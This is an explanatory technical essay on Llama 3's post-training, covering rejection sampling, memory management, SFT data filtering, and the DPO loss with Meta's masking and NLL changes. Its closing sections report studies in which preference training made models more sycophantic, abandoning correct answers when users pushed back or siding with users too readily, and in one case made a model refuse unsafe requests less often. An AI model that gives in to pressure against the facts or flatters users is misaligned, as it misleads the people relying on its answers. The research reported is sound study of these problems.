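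Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a much larger gap when the samples were not fresh. He trained a 4-billion-parameter model on at most 100 counting problems. For rejection sampling, he drew 192 answers per problem from the base model once and fine-tuned on all the correct ones. GRPO, trained on the same problems, scored 8.4 to 10.9 points higher. Three rounds of resampling recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, though re-running an evaluation on another machine could shift a score by up to 2.3. Most of GRPO's gains were on hard problems, which supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers in one of the rejection-sampling sets. Meta's rule of keeping one answer per prompt avoids that imbalance.

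Llama 3's method falls between the ones tested in these experiments. Meta refreshed its sampling model once per round, far less often than Xiong and colleagues did, and its DPO step trains on rejected answers, which rejection sampling does not. Both experiments checked answers against known solutions, so they give little evidence about prompts where a reward model must judge the answers. Lambert notes that rejection sampling with a reward model has no fully open reproduction, and suspects that training the reward model involves some subtle tricks.

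### Fitting more answers into memory

Selecting one answer from 20 means discarding 95% of the text the model writes, so generation speed limits how large $K$ can be. Memory often limits that speed. For every token in a conversation, the model stores vectors called keys and values, which it needs to compute each later token. In one 13-billion-parameter model, these vectors take up 800 kilobytes per token, or up to 1.6 gigabytes for a 2,048-token sequence (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*).

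Earlier systems reserved one continuous stretch of memory for each answer, large enough for the maximum length. Most answers are shorter, and only 20 to 38% of the cache memory held actual tokens. PagedAttention divides the cache into small fixed-size blocks, which can be anywhere in memory, and assigns a new block only when an answer needs one. Operating systems manage a computer's memory in a similar way.

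The blocks also let the $K$ answers share one copy of the prompt's keys and values. In Llama 3's preference data, a prompt with its earlier dialogue averages about 758 tokens and an answer 284. Storing the prompt separately for each of 20 answers would take up 20,832 tokens of cache, while sharing one copy takes up 6,438, or 69% less. The saving is large because Meta's prompts include long dialogues. By contrast, in an experiment by Kwon and colleagues with several samples per request, prompts accounted for only 12% of the cache.

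A system that assigns memory on demand can start more answers than it has room to finish. It must then move some of the cache out of the GPU's memory and bring it back later. Meta avoided this by setting a maximum answer length and starting a request only when enough memory was free for an answer of that length. This leaves some memory idle when answers turn out short, but no request has to stop halfway. Together, these measures more than doubled the throughput of rejection sampling. The same hardware can therefore sample 20 answers per prompt in the time 10 took before, which moves the average selected answer from the 91st percentile of the reward model's scores to the 95th.

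## The supervised fine-tuning data and how it was filtered

Meta added the answers selected by rejection sampling to a larger dataset and fine-tuned the pre-trained checkpoint on all of it. The loss was the cross-entropy on the target tokens, with the prompt tokens masked. For its largest models, Meta used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and 8,500 to 9,000 training steps, and found that these settings worked well across rounds and data mixes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives no batch size for this stage, so we can't calculate how many examples the model saw from the number of steps.

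Meta calls this stage supervised fine-tuning "even though many of the training targets are model-generated". It is "supervised" because every prompt comes with a target answer, and the loss is computed the same way whoever wrote that answer. But a model that imitates another model's answers also picks up that model's errors and verbal habits, and Meta gives this as the reason for cleaning the data so carefully.

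### Sources and proportions

The fine-tuning data came from three sources: the annotators' prompts with rejection-sampled answers, synthetic examples for particular capabilities, and small amounts of human-curated data. The table shows each category's share of the final helpfulness mix and of the preference data. The last column gives each category's share of the target tokens, calculated from the other columns.

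| Category | Share of SFT examples | Share of preference comparisons | Tokens in context | Tokens in final answer | Share of target tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 52.66% | 81.99% | 656.7 | 317.1 | 53.8% |
| Reasoning and tools | 21.19% | 5.89% | 359.8 | 301.9 | 20.6% |
| Code | 14.89% | 6.93% | 378.8 | 374.5 | 18.0% |
| Exam-like | 8.14% | – | 124.4 | 173.4 | 4.5% |
| Multilingual | 3.01% | 5.19% | 230.8 | 289.7 | 2.8% |
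| Long context | 0.11% | – | 37,395.2 | 740.5 | 0.3% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 535.7 | 310.4 | 100% |

General English makes up a much smaller share of the fine-tuning data than of the preference data, and the multilingual share is also smaller. The share of code is about twice as large, and that of reasoning and tools is 3.6 times as large. This is likely because a person has to read two answers for every preference comparison, while a model can write coding and mathematics exercises in bulk and software can check many of the results. Answers about reasoning and tools are also longer than in the preference data (302 tokens against 130), perhaps because the synthetic solutions include their steps.

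Meta adjusted the mix in every round to improve results across a wide range of benchmarks. In the final mix, it repeated some high-quality sources several times and used only part of others.

### How much of it people wrote

When Scialom told Latent Space that humans wrote almost none of the answers, he was describing the start of Llama 3's post-training. The podcast's summary omits "almost" from the quote. Meta needed a passable chat model before it could collect preferences, and it used Llama 2's answers because it expected paid writers to write worse ones.

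Lambert says that models such as Llama 2 were not yet reliable enough to generate or supervise training data, and that this changed with GPT-4-class models. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Meta needed Llama 2's answers only to start the first round and sampled from increasingly strong Llama 3 models in later rounds.

Scialom's remark also roughly fits the paper's "small amounts of human-curated data", since people can curate an answer without having written it. The paper gives a detailed breakdown only for the multilingual data, of which 2.4% is annotation by linguists and native speakers, or 0.07% of the whole mix if the percentage counts examples. Another 44.2% of the multilingual data comes from existing datasets, including exam questions and translated texts, which Meta rewrote as dialogues. People originally wrote much of that material, so "no human-written answers"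 is a slight exaggeration even for the final data. Still, people contributed mostly by writing prompts and making the comparisons that trained the reward model.

### Rules against bad habits

In the early rounds, Meta noticed that its data contained too many emojis and exclamation points, so it wrote rules to remove or modify those examples. Without these rules, the overuse could have carried over from one round's model to the next.

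An assistant sometimes has good reason to apologize, so Meta balanced the proportion of examples containing overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize" rather than removing them all.

### Scoring topic, quality and difficulty

Meta then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to classify every example by topic, both broadly ("mathematical reasoning") and narrowly ("geometry and trigonometry"). With these labels, a developer can see whether the data has, for example, plenty of algebra but little geometry.

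Meta judged the quality of examples in two ways. It scored them with the reward model and counted the top quarter as high quality. It also had a Llama 3 checkpoint rate them, and counted only those with the maximum rating as high quality. The checkpoint rated general English examples on a three-point scale for accuracy, instruction following, and tone and presentation. It rated code on a two-point scale for bugs and for whether the answer did what the user intended.

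The two signals often disagreed, and Meta kept an example if either one marked it as high quality. Suppose the judge gives full marks to 40% of examples and the reward model independently passes 25%. Then 10% pass both tests and 55% pass at least one, so accepting either signal gives a dataset more than five times as large as requiring both. Meta accepted either signal because this gave the best recall on an internal test set, meaning that it kept the largest share of the good examples. Its recall can't be lower than that of a single filter, because it keeps every good example that either filter would keep alone. However, more bad examples may also get in, and Meta does not report how many did. The landlord's note that gives the wrong day could stay in the data because the reward model scores it highly for its friendly tone, even if the judge marks it down for accuracy.

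Taking the top quarter of all reward scores may also favor easy prompts, as pooling would in rejection sampling.

Meta also measured difficulty in two ways. The first, from *#InsTag* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), counts the separate intentions in a prompt. The landlord's request might get two tags, one for writing a notice and one for the length limit. If he also asked for a formal tone and a Spanish version, it might get four and count as more complex. Lu and colleagues had ChatGPT make up its own tags, which produced near-synonyms such as "information request" and "request for information". They dropped tags that occurred fewer than 20 times and merged variants, leaving about 6,600. GPT-4 judged the resulting tags entirely correct for 96.1% of the prompts it checked. Meta used Llama 3 70B as the tagger. Counting tags is a rough measure, since a request to prove a hard theorem may contain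 only one intention.

For the second measure, Llama 3 rated the difficulty of each dialogue on a three-point scale. In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, which Meta cites, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found a problem with simple ratings. When ChatGPT rated prompts one at a time, it gave most of them similar scores. It made finer distinctions when it ranked six versions of the same prompt together, each of different complexity. The researchers trained a small model to predict these finer scores.

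Liu and colleagues then used each measure to pick 6,000 examples from a pool of 50,000, fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on them, and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. The model got 5.73 with examples picked by the finer scores, 5.16 with those picked by the one-at-a-time ratings, and 5.84 with 6,000 random examples. The pool had been drawn at random from 300,000 good examples, and choosing from all of them by the finer scores gave 6.27. On a weaker pool of data, the finer scores beat random selection even with 50,000 examples to choose from, 5.29 to 4.93. Llama 3 is a better judge than the ChatGPT of 2023, but a three-point scale still leaves many ties.

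### Removing near-duplicates

The last step removes dialogues with almost the same meaning but different wording. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) call such pairs semantic duplicates in *SemDeDup*. A search for identical text misses them, so their method converts each item into a vector and measures the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

Comparing every pair would take too long in a large dataset, so the method first groups similar items into clusters and compares items only within each cluster. For a million dialogues in a thousand equal clusters, this reduces the number of comparisons from about 500 billion to 500 million, but it misses duplicates that fall in different clusters.

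Meta clustered complete dialogues using RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model. Within each cluster it sorted the dialogues by quality score times difficulty score. It then went down the list and kept a dialogue only if its highest similarity to the earlier ones was below a threshold. Here is an invented cluster of five dialogues, with both scores running from 1 to 3 and a threshold of 0.9, the value that Liu and colleagues used:

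| Order | Dialogue | Quality × difficulty | Highest similarity to a kept dialogue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two-sentence water notice, plus a text message under 100 characters | 3 × 3 = 9 | – | Kept |
| 2 | Letter announcing a rent increase, with the notice period | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0.71 | Kept |
| 3 | Water notice, plus a text message of any length | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.95 | Dropped |
| 4 | Two-sentence water notice | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0.88 | Kept |
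| 5 | The same notice for Thursday | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.98 | Dropped |

The first dialogue is always kept. The third is dropped because it is too close to the first, and the fifth because it is almost identical to the fourth. Whether the fourth is kept depends on which dialogues it is compared with. Suppose its similarity to the third is 0.93. Liu and colleagues compare each candidate only with those already selected, so their method would keep the fourth. Meta says it compares each example with those "seen so far in the cluster", which could include the dropped ones. In that case the fourth would be dropped too, and the data would lose its only plain two-sentence notice.

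Because the scores are multiplied, a mediocre answer to a moderately hard request (2 × 2) ranks above an excellent answer to an easy one (3 × 1), and would be kept over it if the two were near-duplicates. The ranking matters only among near-duplicates, so a dialogue that resembles nothing else in its cluster stays in, however low its score. Abbas and colleagues did not use quality at this step, and kept the item least similar to the center of its cluster.

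### Does the filtering help?

Meta published no comparison of its filtered data with a random selection of the same size. It reported that a strict filter for code at first lowered benchmark results because it removed too many hard prompts. Most other evidence on filtering comes from much smaller models.

Filtering by quality helps most when the data is poor. Liu and colleagues chose 6,000 examples with a quality measure built like their difficulty measure. This raised the MT-Bench score from 5.84 to 6.19 on the good pool and from 4.93 to 5.67 on the weaker one. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found that data filtered by DeepSeek-V3 was better than random data for fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat, although random selection sometimes did as well at intermediate dataset sizes.

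Crude measures can come close to sophisticated ones. Liu and colleagues got a grade of 5.65 on the weaker pool by taking the longest answers. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four simple measures on Llama 3.1 8B and a Qwen model of similar size. They split the data into three parts with equal numbers of tokens and trained on each part separately. The best predictor of a useful example was the length of its answer relative to its prompt. This makes sense when most of the training signal comes from answer tokens, as it does in Llama 3, which masks prompt tokens. However, the models differed clearly in how well they predicted held-out text, but much less in the graded quality of their own answers. Selecting by this ratio would also work badly for Llama 3's long-document examples, which have about 50 tokens of context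 for every answer token and teach a skill that short examples cannot.

The case for choosing difficult examples is weaker. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested five difficulty scores on Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, using three multiple-choice datasets. Random selection often worked as well as selecting by difficulty, or better. The hard examples tended to come from a narrow part of the dataset, and accuracy was lower when a selection's distribution over clusters differed more from that of the full data. They then sampled one example at random from each of many clusters, which worked about as well as random selection on these datasets.

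They also tried this on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3's SFT data, a varied mix more like Meta's. When trained on a quarter of the examples, OLMo 2 solved 40.2% of the problems on a coding benchmark if the selection covered all clusters, 37.5% if it was random, and at most 32.3% if it favored difficult examples. Trained on all the examples, it solved 45.9%. On a broad knowledge test, however, training on 5% of the data, chosen for coverage, gave a slightly higher score than training on the full set.

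In one experiment directly relevant to Meta's sorting rule, they took the hardest example from each cluster of the multiple-choice datasets instead of a random one. They saw no gain, and sometimes a loss when they kept little data. They measured difficulty by how low a probability the model assigned to the text, which is a poor substitute for a judge's rating. When Liu and colleagues selected for improbable answers, they got mostly very short ones and a grade of just 4.06. The cluster experiment therefore casts some doubt on multiplying by difficulty, but it supports removing near-duplicates, which preserves coverage. Developers have continued to remove them. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small models, semantic deduplication removed more SFT data than any other filter.

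Difficulty may still be useful when combined with other criteria, or when the dataset must be very small. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes cutting 59,000 reasoning questions to 1,000 using quality, difficulty and diversity together, and reports that each criterion alone gave a worse dataset. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that the best difficulty level depends on the amount of data.

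Meta filtered the SFT data for its next models more heavily. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports that Meta used Llama models to tag easy examples and removed more than half of the SFT data for Llama 4 Maverick and 95% for the much larger Behemoth. Meta's reason was that too much SFT limited exploration in the reinforcement learning that followed. Llama 3 had no such stage after SFT, so Meta had less reason to discard its easy examples.

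## The DPO step and Meta's two changes to its loss

After supervised fine-tuning, Meta trained the model on the annotators' comparisons using direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and showed that a simple classification loss can be used to pursue the same objective as PPO.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from PPO's objective, which for one prompt $x$ is

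$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The average of the log ratio is the KL divergence. Now define a new distribution, which takes the reference model's answers and multiplies the probability of each by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

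Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

and substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

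Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation for the reward shows that a policy also determines the reward for which it is optimal, apart from the term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is the same for all answers to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so that term cancels. With the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, the reward model's loss becomes

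$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right].$$

The scaled margin $m$ measures how much training has raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Each answer's log ratio, times $\beta$, serves as its score, so the language model is also a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, for any reward function there is a policy whose scores match it up to a constant for each prompt. The constant doesn't matter, because adding it to all the scores for a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

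The gradient shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big].$$

Each step pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down with the same weight. That weight depends on $\sigma(-m)$, which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.05 at 3. Pairs that the model already separates well therefore have little influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

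### Beta and the reference model

Meta set $\beta$ to 0.1 and used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the same as in SFT. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Suppose the landlord's two-sentence note has a reward 1.5 higher than the long apologetic one. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy raises the odds of the short note over the long one by a factor of $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{15}$, about 3.3 million. The change per token can still be small, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In a 284-token answer, the average length in Llama 3's preference data, a change of 15 in the total log-probability is about 0.05 per token.

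The policy and the reference model start out identical, so every pair begins with a margin of 0 and a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model that wrote the answers in the pairs as the reference. If that model is not available, they fine-tune a model on the chosen answers and use it instead. Meta doesn't name its reference model, but it probably used each round's SFT model, since DPO training started from that model.

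### Why Meta used recent pairs

Meta mainly used the latest comparisons for DPO because the answers in them were closer to what the current policy would generate. The match was still only approximate, since each round's policy was a new SFT model that resembled the earlier models largely through training on their answers.

Old pairs are less useful for training because they often correct mistakes the model no longer makes. Suppose an early model ended the landlord's note with a row of emojis, and the annotator rejected it. After a few rounds of cleaner data, the model might write such a note once in a billion tries. Reducing this to once in a trillion would make no practical difference. But DPO gives the pair the same initial weight as any other, because the margin measures how much the model has changed from the reference model, not how likely the answer is.

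Lowering the probability of an already improbable answer can also do harm. Suppose three next words are possible at some point in a rejected answer, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. If the answer uses the first word, one large gradient step against it changes the probabilities to 0.57, 0.42 and 0.01, so the second word gains. If the answer uses the third word, the same step changes them to 0.78, 0.22 and 0.002. The second word loses about a quarter of its probability, although no annotator objected to it, and the first word, already the most likely, gains.

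Researchers call this the squeezing effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) recommends weakening the push against a rejected answer only when that answer has become very improbable, since many rejected answers still carry useful information. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones are more probable when DPO starts. Meta's use of recent pairs also helps with this, without deliberately teaching the model bad answers.

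There is good evidence that fresh pairs help. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), DPO with repeated sampling and annotation consistently beat DPO on a fixed dataset, though it required more resources. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) compared using fresh pairs with using more pairs. They trained Llama 2 70B Chat on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. After one iteration, the model solved 73.1% of the test problems. Using twice as many pairs from the same starting model raised this to 74.8%, while a second iteration, with new pairs from the updated model, raised it to 78.0%. The result applies only partly to Llama 3, because the second iteration also continued training the updated model, whereas Meta's rounds went back to the pre-trained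 checkpoint.

### How the loss can fall while the good answer gets less likely

DPO's loss depends on the difference between two log ratios, so it can improve even if both answers become less likely. Suppose that training lowers the log-probability of the landlord's short note by 2 and that of the long one by 12. The scaled margin is then

$$m = 0.1 \times [(-2) - (-12)] = 1.0,$$

and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.31. The model now prefers the short note much more strongly to the long one. But the short note itself has only $e^{-2}$, or 14%, of its former probability. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which may be better or worse, and the pair contains no information about them.

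Several other outcomes give the same loss of 0.31. For example, the short note could stay where it was while the long one falls by 10, or rise by 5 while the long one falls by 5. Meta made two changes to the loss, one that removes certain tokens from the comparison and one that favors outcomes in which the chosen answer stays likely.

### Masking the formatting tokens

Meta found that including the chat format's header and termination tokens in the DPO loss could lead to undesired model behavior, such as repeating the end of an answer or abruptly generating a termination token.

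Its hypothesis is that when the same tokens occur in both answers, the loss has to make them both more and less likely. For example, both of the landlord's notes end with an end-of-turn token. DPO makes that token more likely after the short note and less likely after the long one, even though the long note's problem was that it went on too long. If the model also becomes less likely to stop at the end of other answers, it may keep going and repeat itself. If it becomes more likely to stop, it may stop too early. This would account for both failures, though Meta published no experiment that tests the explanation.

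The conflict arises only after the two answers diverge. If both begin with the same token, the text before it is also the same, so the upward and downward pushes on its probability cancel exactly. Past that point, a token that appears in both answers follows different text in each, so the pushes no longer cancel, but they still act on the same weights.

Meta's solution is to leave header and termination tokens out of the log-probabilities:

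$$\log \pi(y \mid x) \;\rightarrow\; \sum_{t \notin F} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $F$ is the set of positions that hold such tokens. Meta does this for both answers. The model still reads the tokens as context, but DPO no longer trains it directly on when to produce them.

The two notes also share ordinary words such as "water" and "Tuesday", which Meta does not mask.

### The NLL term

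The second change adds a negative log-likelihood (NLL) loss on the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.2:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - 0.2\, \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x).$$

The NLL term is the same kind of loss as in SFT. According to Meta, it preserves the desired formatting and prevents the log-probability of the chosen answers from falling. Meta does not specify whether the NLL term includes the tokens that it masks in the DPO term. If the NLL term does include them, it continues to teach the model where to stop.

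Meta also doesn't say whether it divides the term by the length of the answer. It describes the term as similar to that of Pang and colleagues, who do divide by length:

$$-\alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|}.$$

The table shows how much this matters in the landlord's example, assuming the short note is 40 tokens long. The last two columns show how much the NLL term adds to the loss compared with the start of training.

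| Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | DPO loss | NLL change, not divided by length | NLL change, divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −12 | 0.31 | +0.40 | +0.010 |
| 0 | −10 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| +5 | −5 | 0.31 | −1.00 | −0.025 |

If the NLL term isn't divided by length, the total loss in the second row is slightly higher than before training, because the NLL term adds 0.40 and the DPO loss falls by only 0.38. With division, the term adds only 0.01, so the model can still reduce its total loss considerably by making both notes less likely.

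Dividing the NLL term by the answer's length in tokens changes its gradient just as much. At the start of training, DPO pushes up the chosen answer's log-probability with a weight of $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. Without division, the NLL term has a weight of 0.2, four times as large, so this stage would include a good deal more supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. With division, the weight is 0.005 for the 40-token note and 0.0007 for an answer of average length.

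It seems more likely that Meta divided the NLL term by length, since Pang and colleagues and later papers that use the term do. If so, Meta's term was weak. Pang and colleagues also used a $\beta$ of 0.1, but they tested NLL weights from 0.25 to 2 and chose 1, five times Meta's weight. Their learning rate was $7 \times 10^{-7}$, about a fourteenth of Meta's, though the effect of a learning rate also depends on the batch size, which Meta doesn't report for DPO.

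### Why chosen answers lose probability

Meta cites Pang and colleagues and an earlier 2024 paper by Pal and colleagues for the problem of falling probabilities. According to *MaPPO* (2025), Pal and colleagues showed mathematically and in experiments that DPO often makes the preferred answer less likely. They suspected that the cause was pairs that differ in only a few tokens, such as two solutions to an arithmetic problem that differ in one digit.

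In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the problem "likelihood displacement" and showed that it can occur even with one prompt and one-token answers. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" as a sign of agreement with a statement. The average probability of "Sure" over ten runs fell from 0.98 to as low as 0.39. Some of the lost probability went to harmless variants of "Sure", but "No", "Never" and "Maybe" also became more likely.

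This happens because the model represents words as vectors, and words with related meanings have similar vectors. DPO moves the model along the difference between the chosen vector and the rejected one. If the two are very similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they have in common, including the part that means "agree". The remaining direction may point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

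For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measured similarity with what they call the CHES score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \|H_c\|^2.$$

Here $H_c$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over all positions in the chosen answer, and $H_r$ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The researchers ranked pairs from a public dataset by this score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs. The chosen answers' probability fell more in subsets with higher scores and rose in those with the lowest. The number of differing tokens, which Pal and colleagues had suspected was the cause, did not predict the fall.

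This makes iterative training harder because, as the models improve, new pairs increasingly consist of two good answers, which may also be similar. Meta's process reduces this risk by using two different models for each comparison and filtering out near-ties. However, the filter relies on annotators' ratings of quality, so it can keep pairs whose answers differ greatly in quality but have much the same content.

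Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace part of the problem to the KL penalty. Let $t$ be the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. The answer's contribution to the divergence is proportional to $t \log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37, rather than at 1, where the probability is unchanged. This does no harm when the penalty covers all possible answers, because their probabilities must add up to one and so cannot all fall. But the DPO loss contains only the two answers in the pair, and Pipano and colleagues prove that it also corresponds to an objective that penalizes only them. If some answer outside the pair has at least as high a reward, the optimal policy for that objective reduces each answer in the pair to at most 37% of its former probability.

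They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarize Reddit posts. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely during the first pass through the data, 99.63% became still less likely in each of the next three passes. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Their $\beta$ was 0.01, a tenth of Meta's, which allows the model to drift much further from the original. With their alternative loss, the win rate stayed at about 51% throughout, but after one pass it was no better than DPO's.

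### When the fall matters, and whether the NLL term helps

A fall in the chosen answer's probability is harmless if equally good answers take its place, and there are usually many good ways to write, for example, a note to tenants. In *AIPO* (2024), a variant of DPO improved a model's performance while the chosen and rejected answers both became less likely, though the paper still added an NLL term to keep training stable. Razin and colleagues think the fall is often benign in general instruction following, given how well DPO has worked there. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that mathematics and reasoning are more vulnerable because only a few answers are correct.

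The results of Pang and colleagues fit this. After one iteration, the model trained using DPO with the NLL term solved 73.1% of the mathematics problems, compared with 61.8% for ordinary DPO on the same pairs. Ordinary DPO made the chosen solutions less likely, while DPO with the added term made them more likely. Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions before ordinary DPO did not help (60.3%). Fine-tuning on them without DPO reached 65.2%, but it made the rejected solutions more likely too. The best result therefore required both imitating the correct solutions and training against the wrong ones.

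Adding an SFT loss was less effective than careful selection of pairs when Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests. They had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two answers to each request and labeled refusals as better than compliance. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. DPO lowered the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant only to increase refusals. Adding the SFT loss prevented the drop. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers, as measured by a length-adjusted CHES score, led to an even higher refusal rate.

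A more recent comparison concerns personal advice. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, trained Qwen3-8B to side with users less readily in conflicts with other people. The method, PlurPO, has the model imagine how the other people involved would react to various answers. Answers acceptable to everyone become the chosen ones. The researchers varied the weight of a length-normalized NLL term, with $\beta$ at 0.1 as in Llama 3. They measured how often the model endorsed the user's action, counting only answers that took a clear side, and how often it answered as a character in the user's story:

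| NLL weight | Endorsed the user's action | Answered as a character |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 80.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 73.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 57.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.6 | 43.4% | 7.8% |
| 0.7 | 49.4% | 10.0% |
| 0.8 | 33.2% | 12.9% |

People who answered the same kinds of questions endorsed the action 52.7% of the time, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose a weight of 0.5. At 0.25, close to Meta's 0.2, the improvement over ordinary DPO was small and within the margin of error. The last column suggests a drawback of the NLL term, which trains the model to imitate whatever the chosen answers contain, including a wrong voice. The researchers had produced some candidate answers by prompting the model to respond from another person's point of view. In another method the paper tested, the model learned from pairs labeled by their agreement with human answers, and ordinary DPO worked better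 than DPO with any of the three NLL weights tried. These experiments measured behavior, not the probability of the chosen answers, so they don't show whether the NLL term worked by keeping that probability from falling.

Keeping the chosen answers probable also doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about company filings, using length-normalized DPO with an NLL weight of 0.5. The chosen answers' probability hardly changed, and at least 96% of the growth in the margin came from pushing down the rejected answers. The model's accuracy in extracting data from filings also hardly changed, but its accuracy in sorting questions into five categories, a task missing from the preference data, fell from 93.8% to 63.6%. Yuan ran no comparison without the NLL term, so the term may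 have limited the damage or contributed to it.

*TELLER* (2026) points out that fresh pairs and the NLL term address different problems. Fresh pairs keep the rejected answers relevant, while the NLL term keeps the chosen ones likely. The paper adds length normalization in the DPO loss as a remedy for a third problem, bias towards answers of a certain length. Meta reports using fresh pairs and the NLL term but not length normalization.

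### Learning to give in from neutral pairs

DPO can also teach a model something that no individual pair seems to contain. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often models abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They asked the models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly. They then challenged each answer in one of 11 ways, such as asking "Are you sure?" or claiming that an expert disagreed, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

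OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, switched 12.5% of the time after SFT and 31.6% after DPO. Its DPO data contained almost no conversations in which a user disputes a fact, and none in which the model wrongly gives in. Chosen answers agreed with users no more often than rejected ones.

The cause appears to be the difference between the models that wrote the answers. In about half the pairs, the chosen answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. On the same test, the large model gave in 13.6% of the time and the small one 0.6%. When Blank and colleagues trained only on pairs from these two models, the student gave in 38.1% of the time. When they swapped the labels, making the small model's answers the chosen ones, the rate was 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates predicted the student's rate well.

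The contrast between chosen and rejected answers mattered more than the chosen answers alone. Fine-tuning on only the chosen answers raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other methods that train on both kinds of answer had at least as strong an effect as DPO. Removing suspicious pairs did not help, even when the researchers discarded 60,000 of the roughly 260,000, which suggests that each pair contributes a little.

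The doubling applies to challenges in which the user offers no alternative answer. In a separate test where the user named a specific wrong answer, OLMo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after it, so DPO made no real difference.

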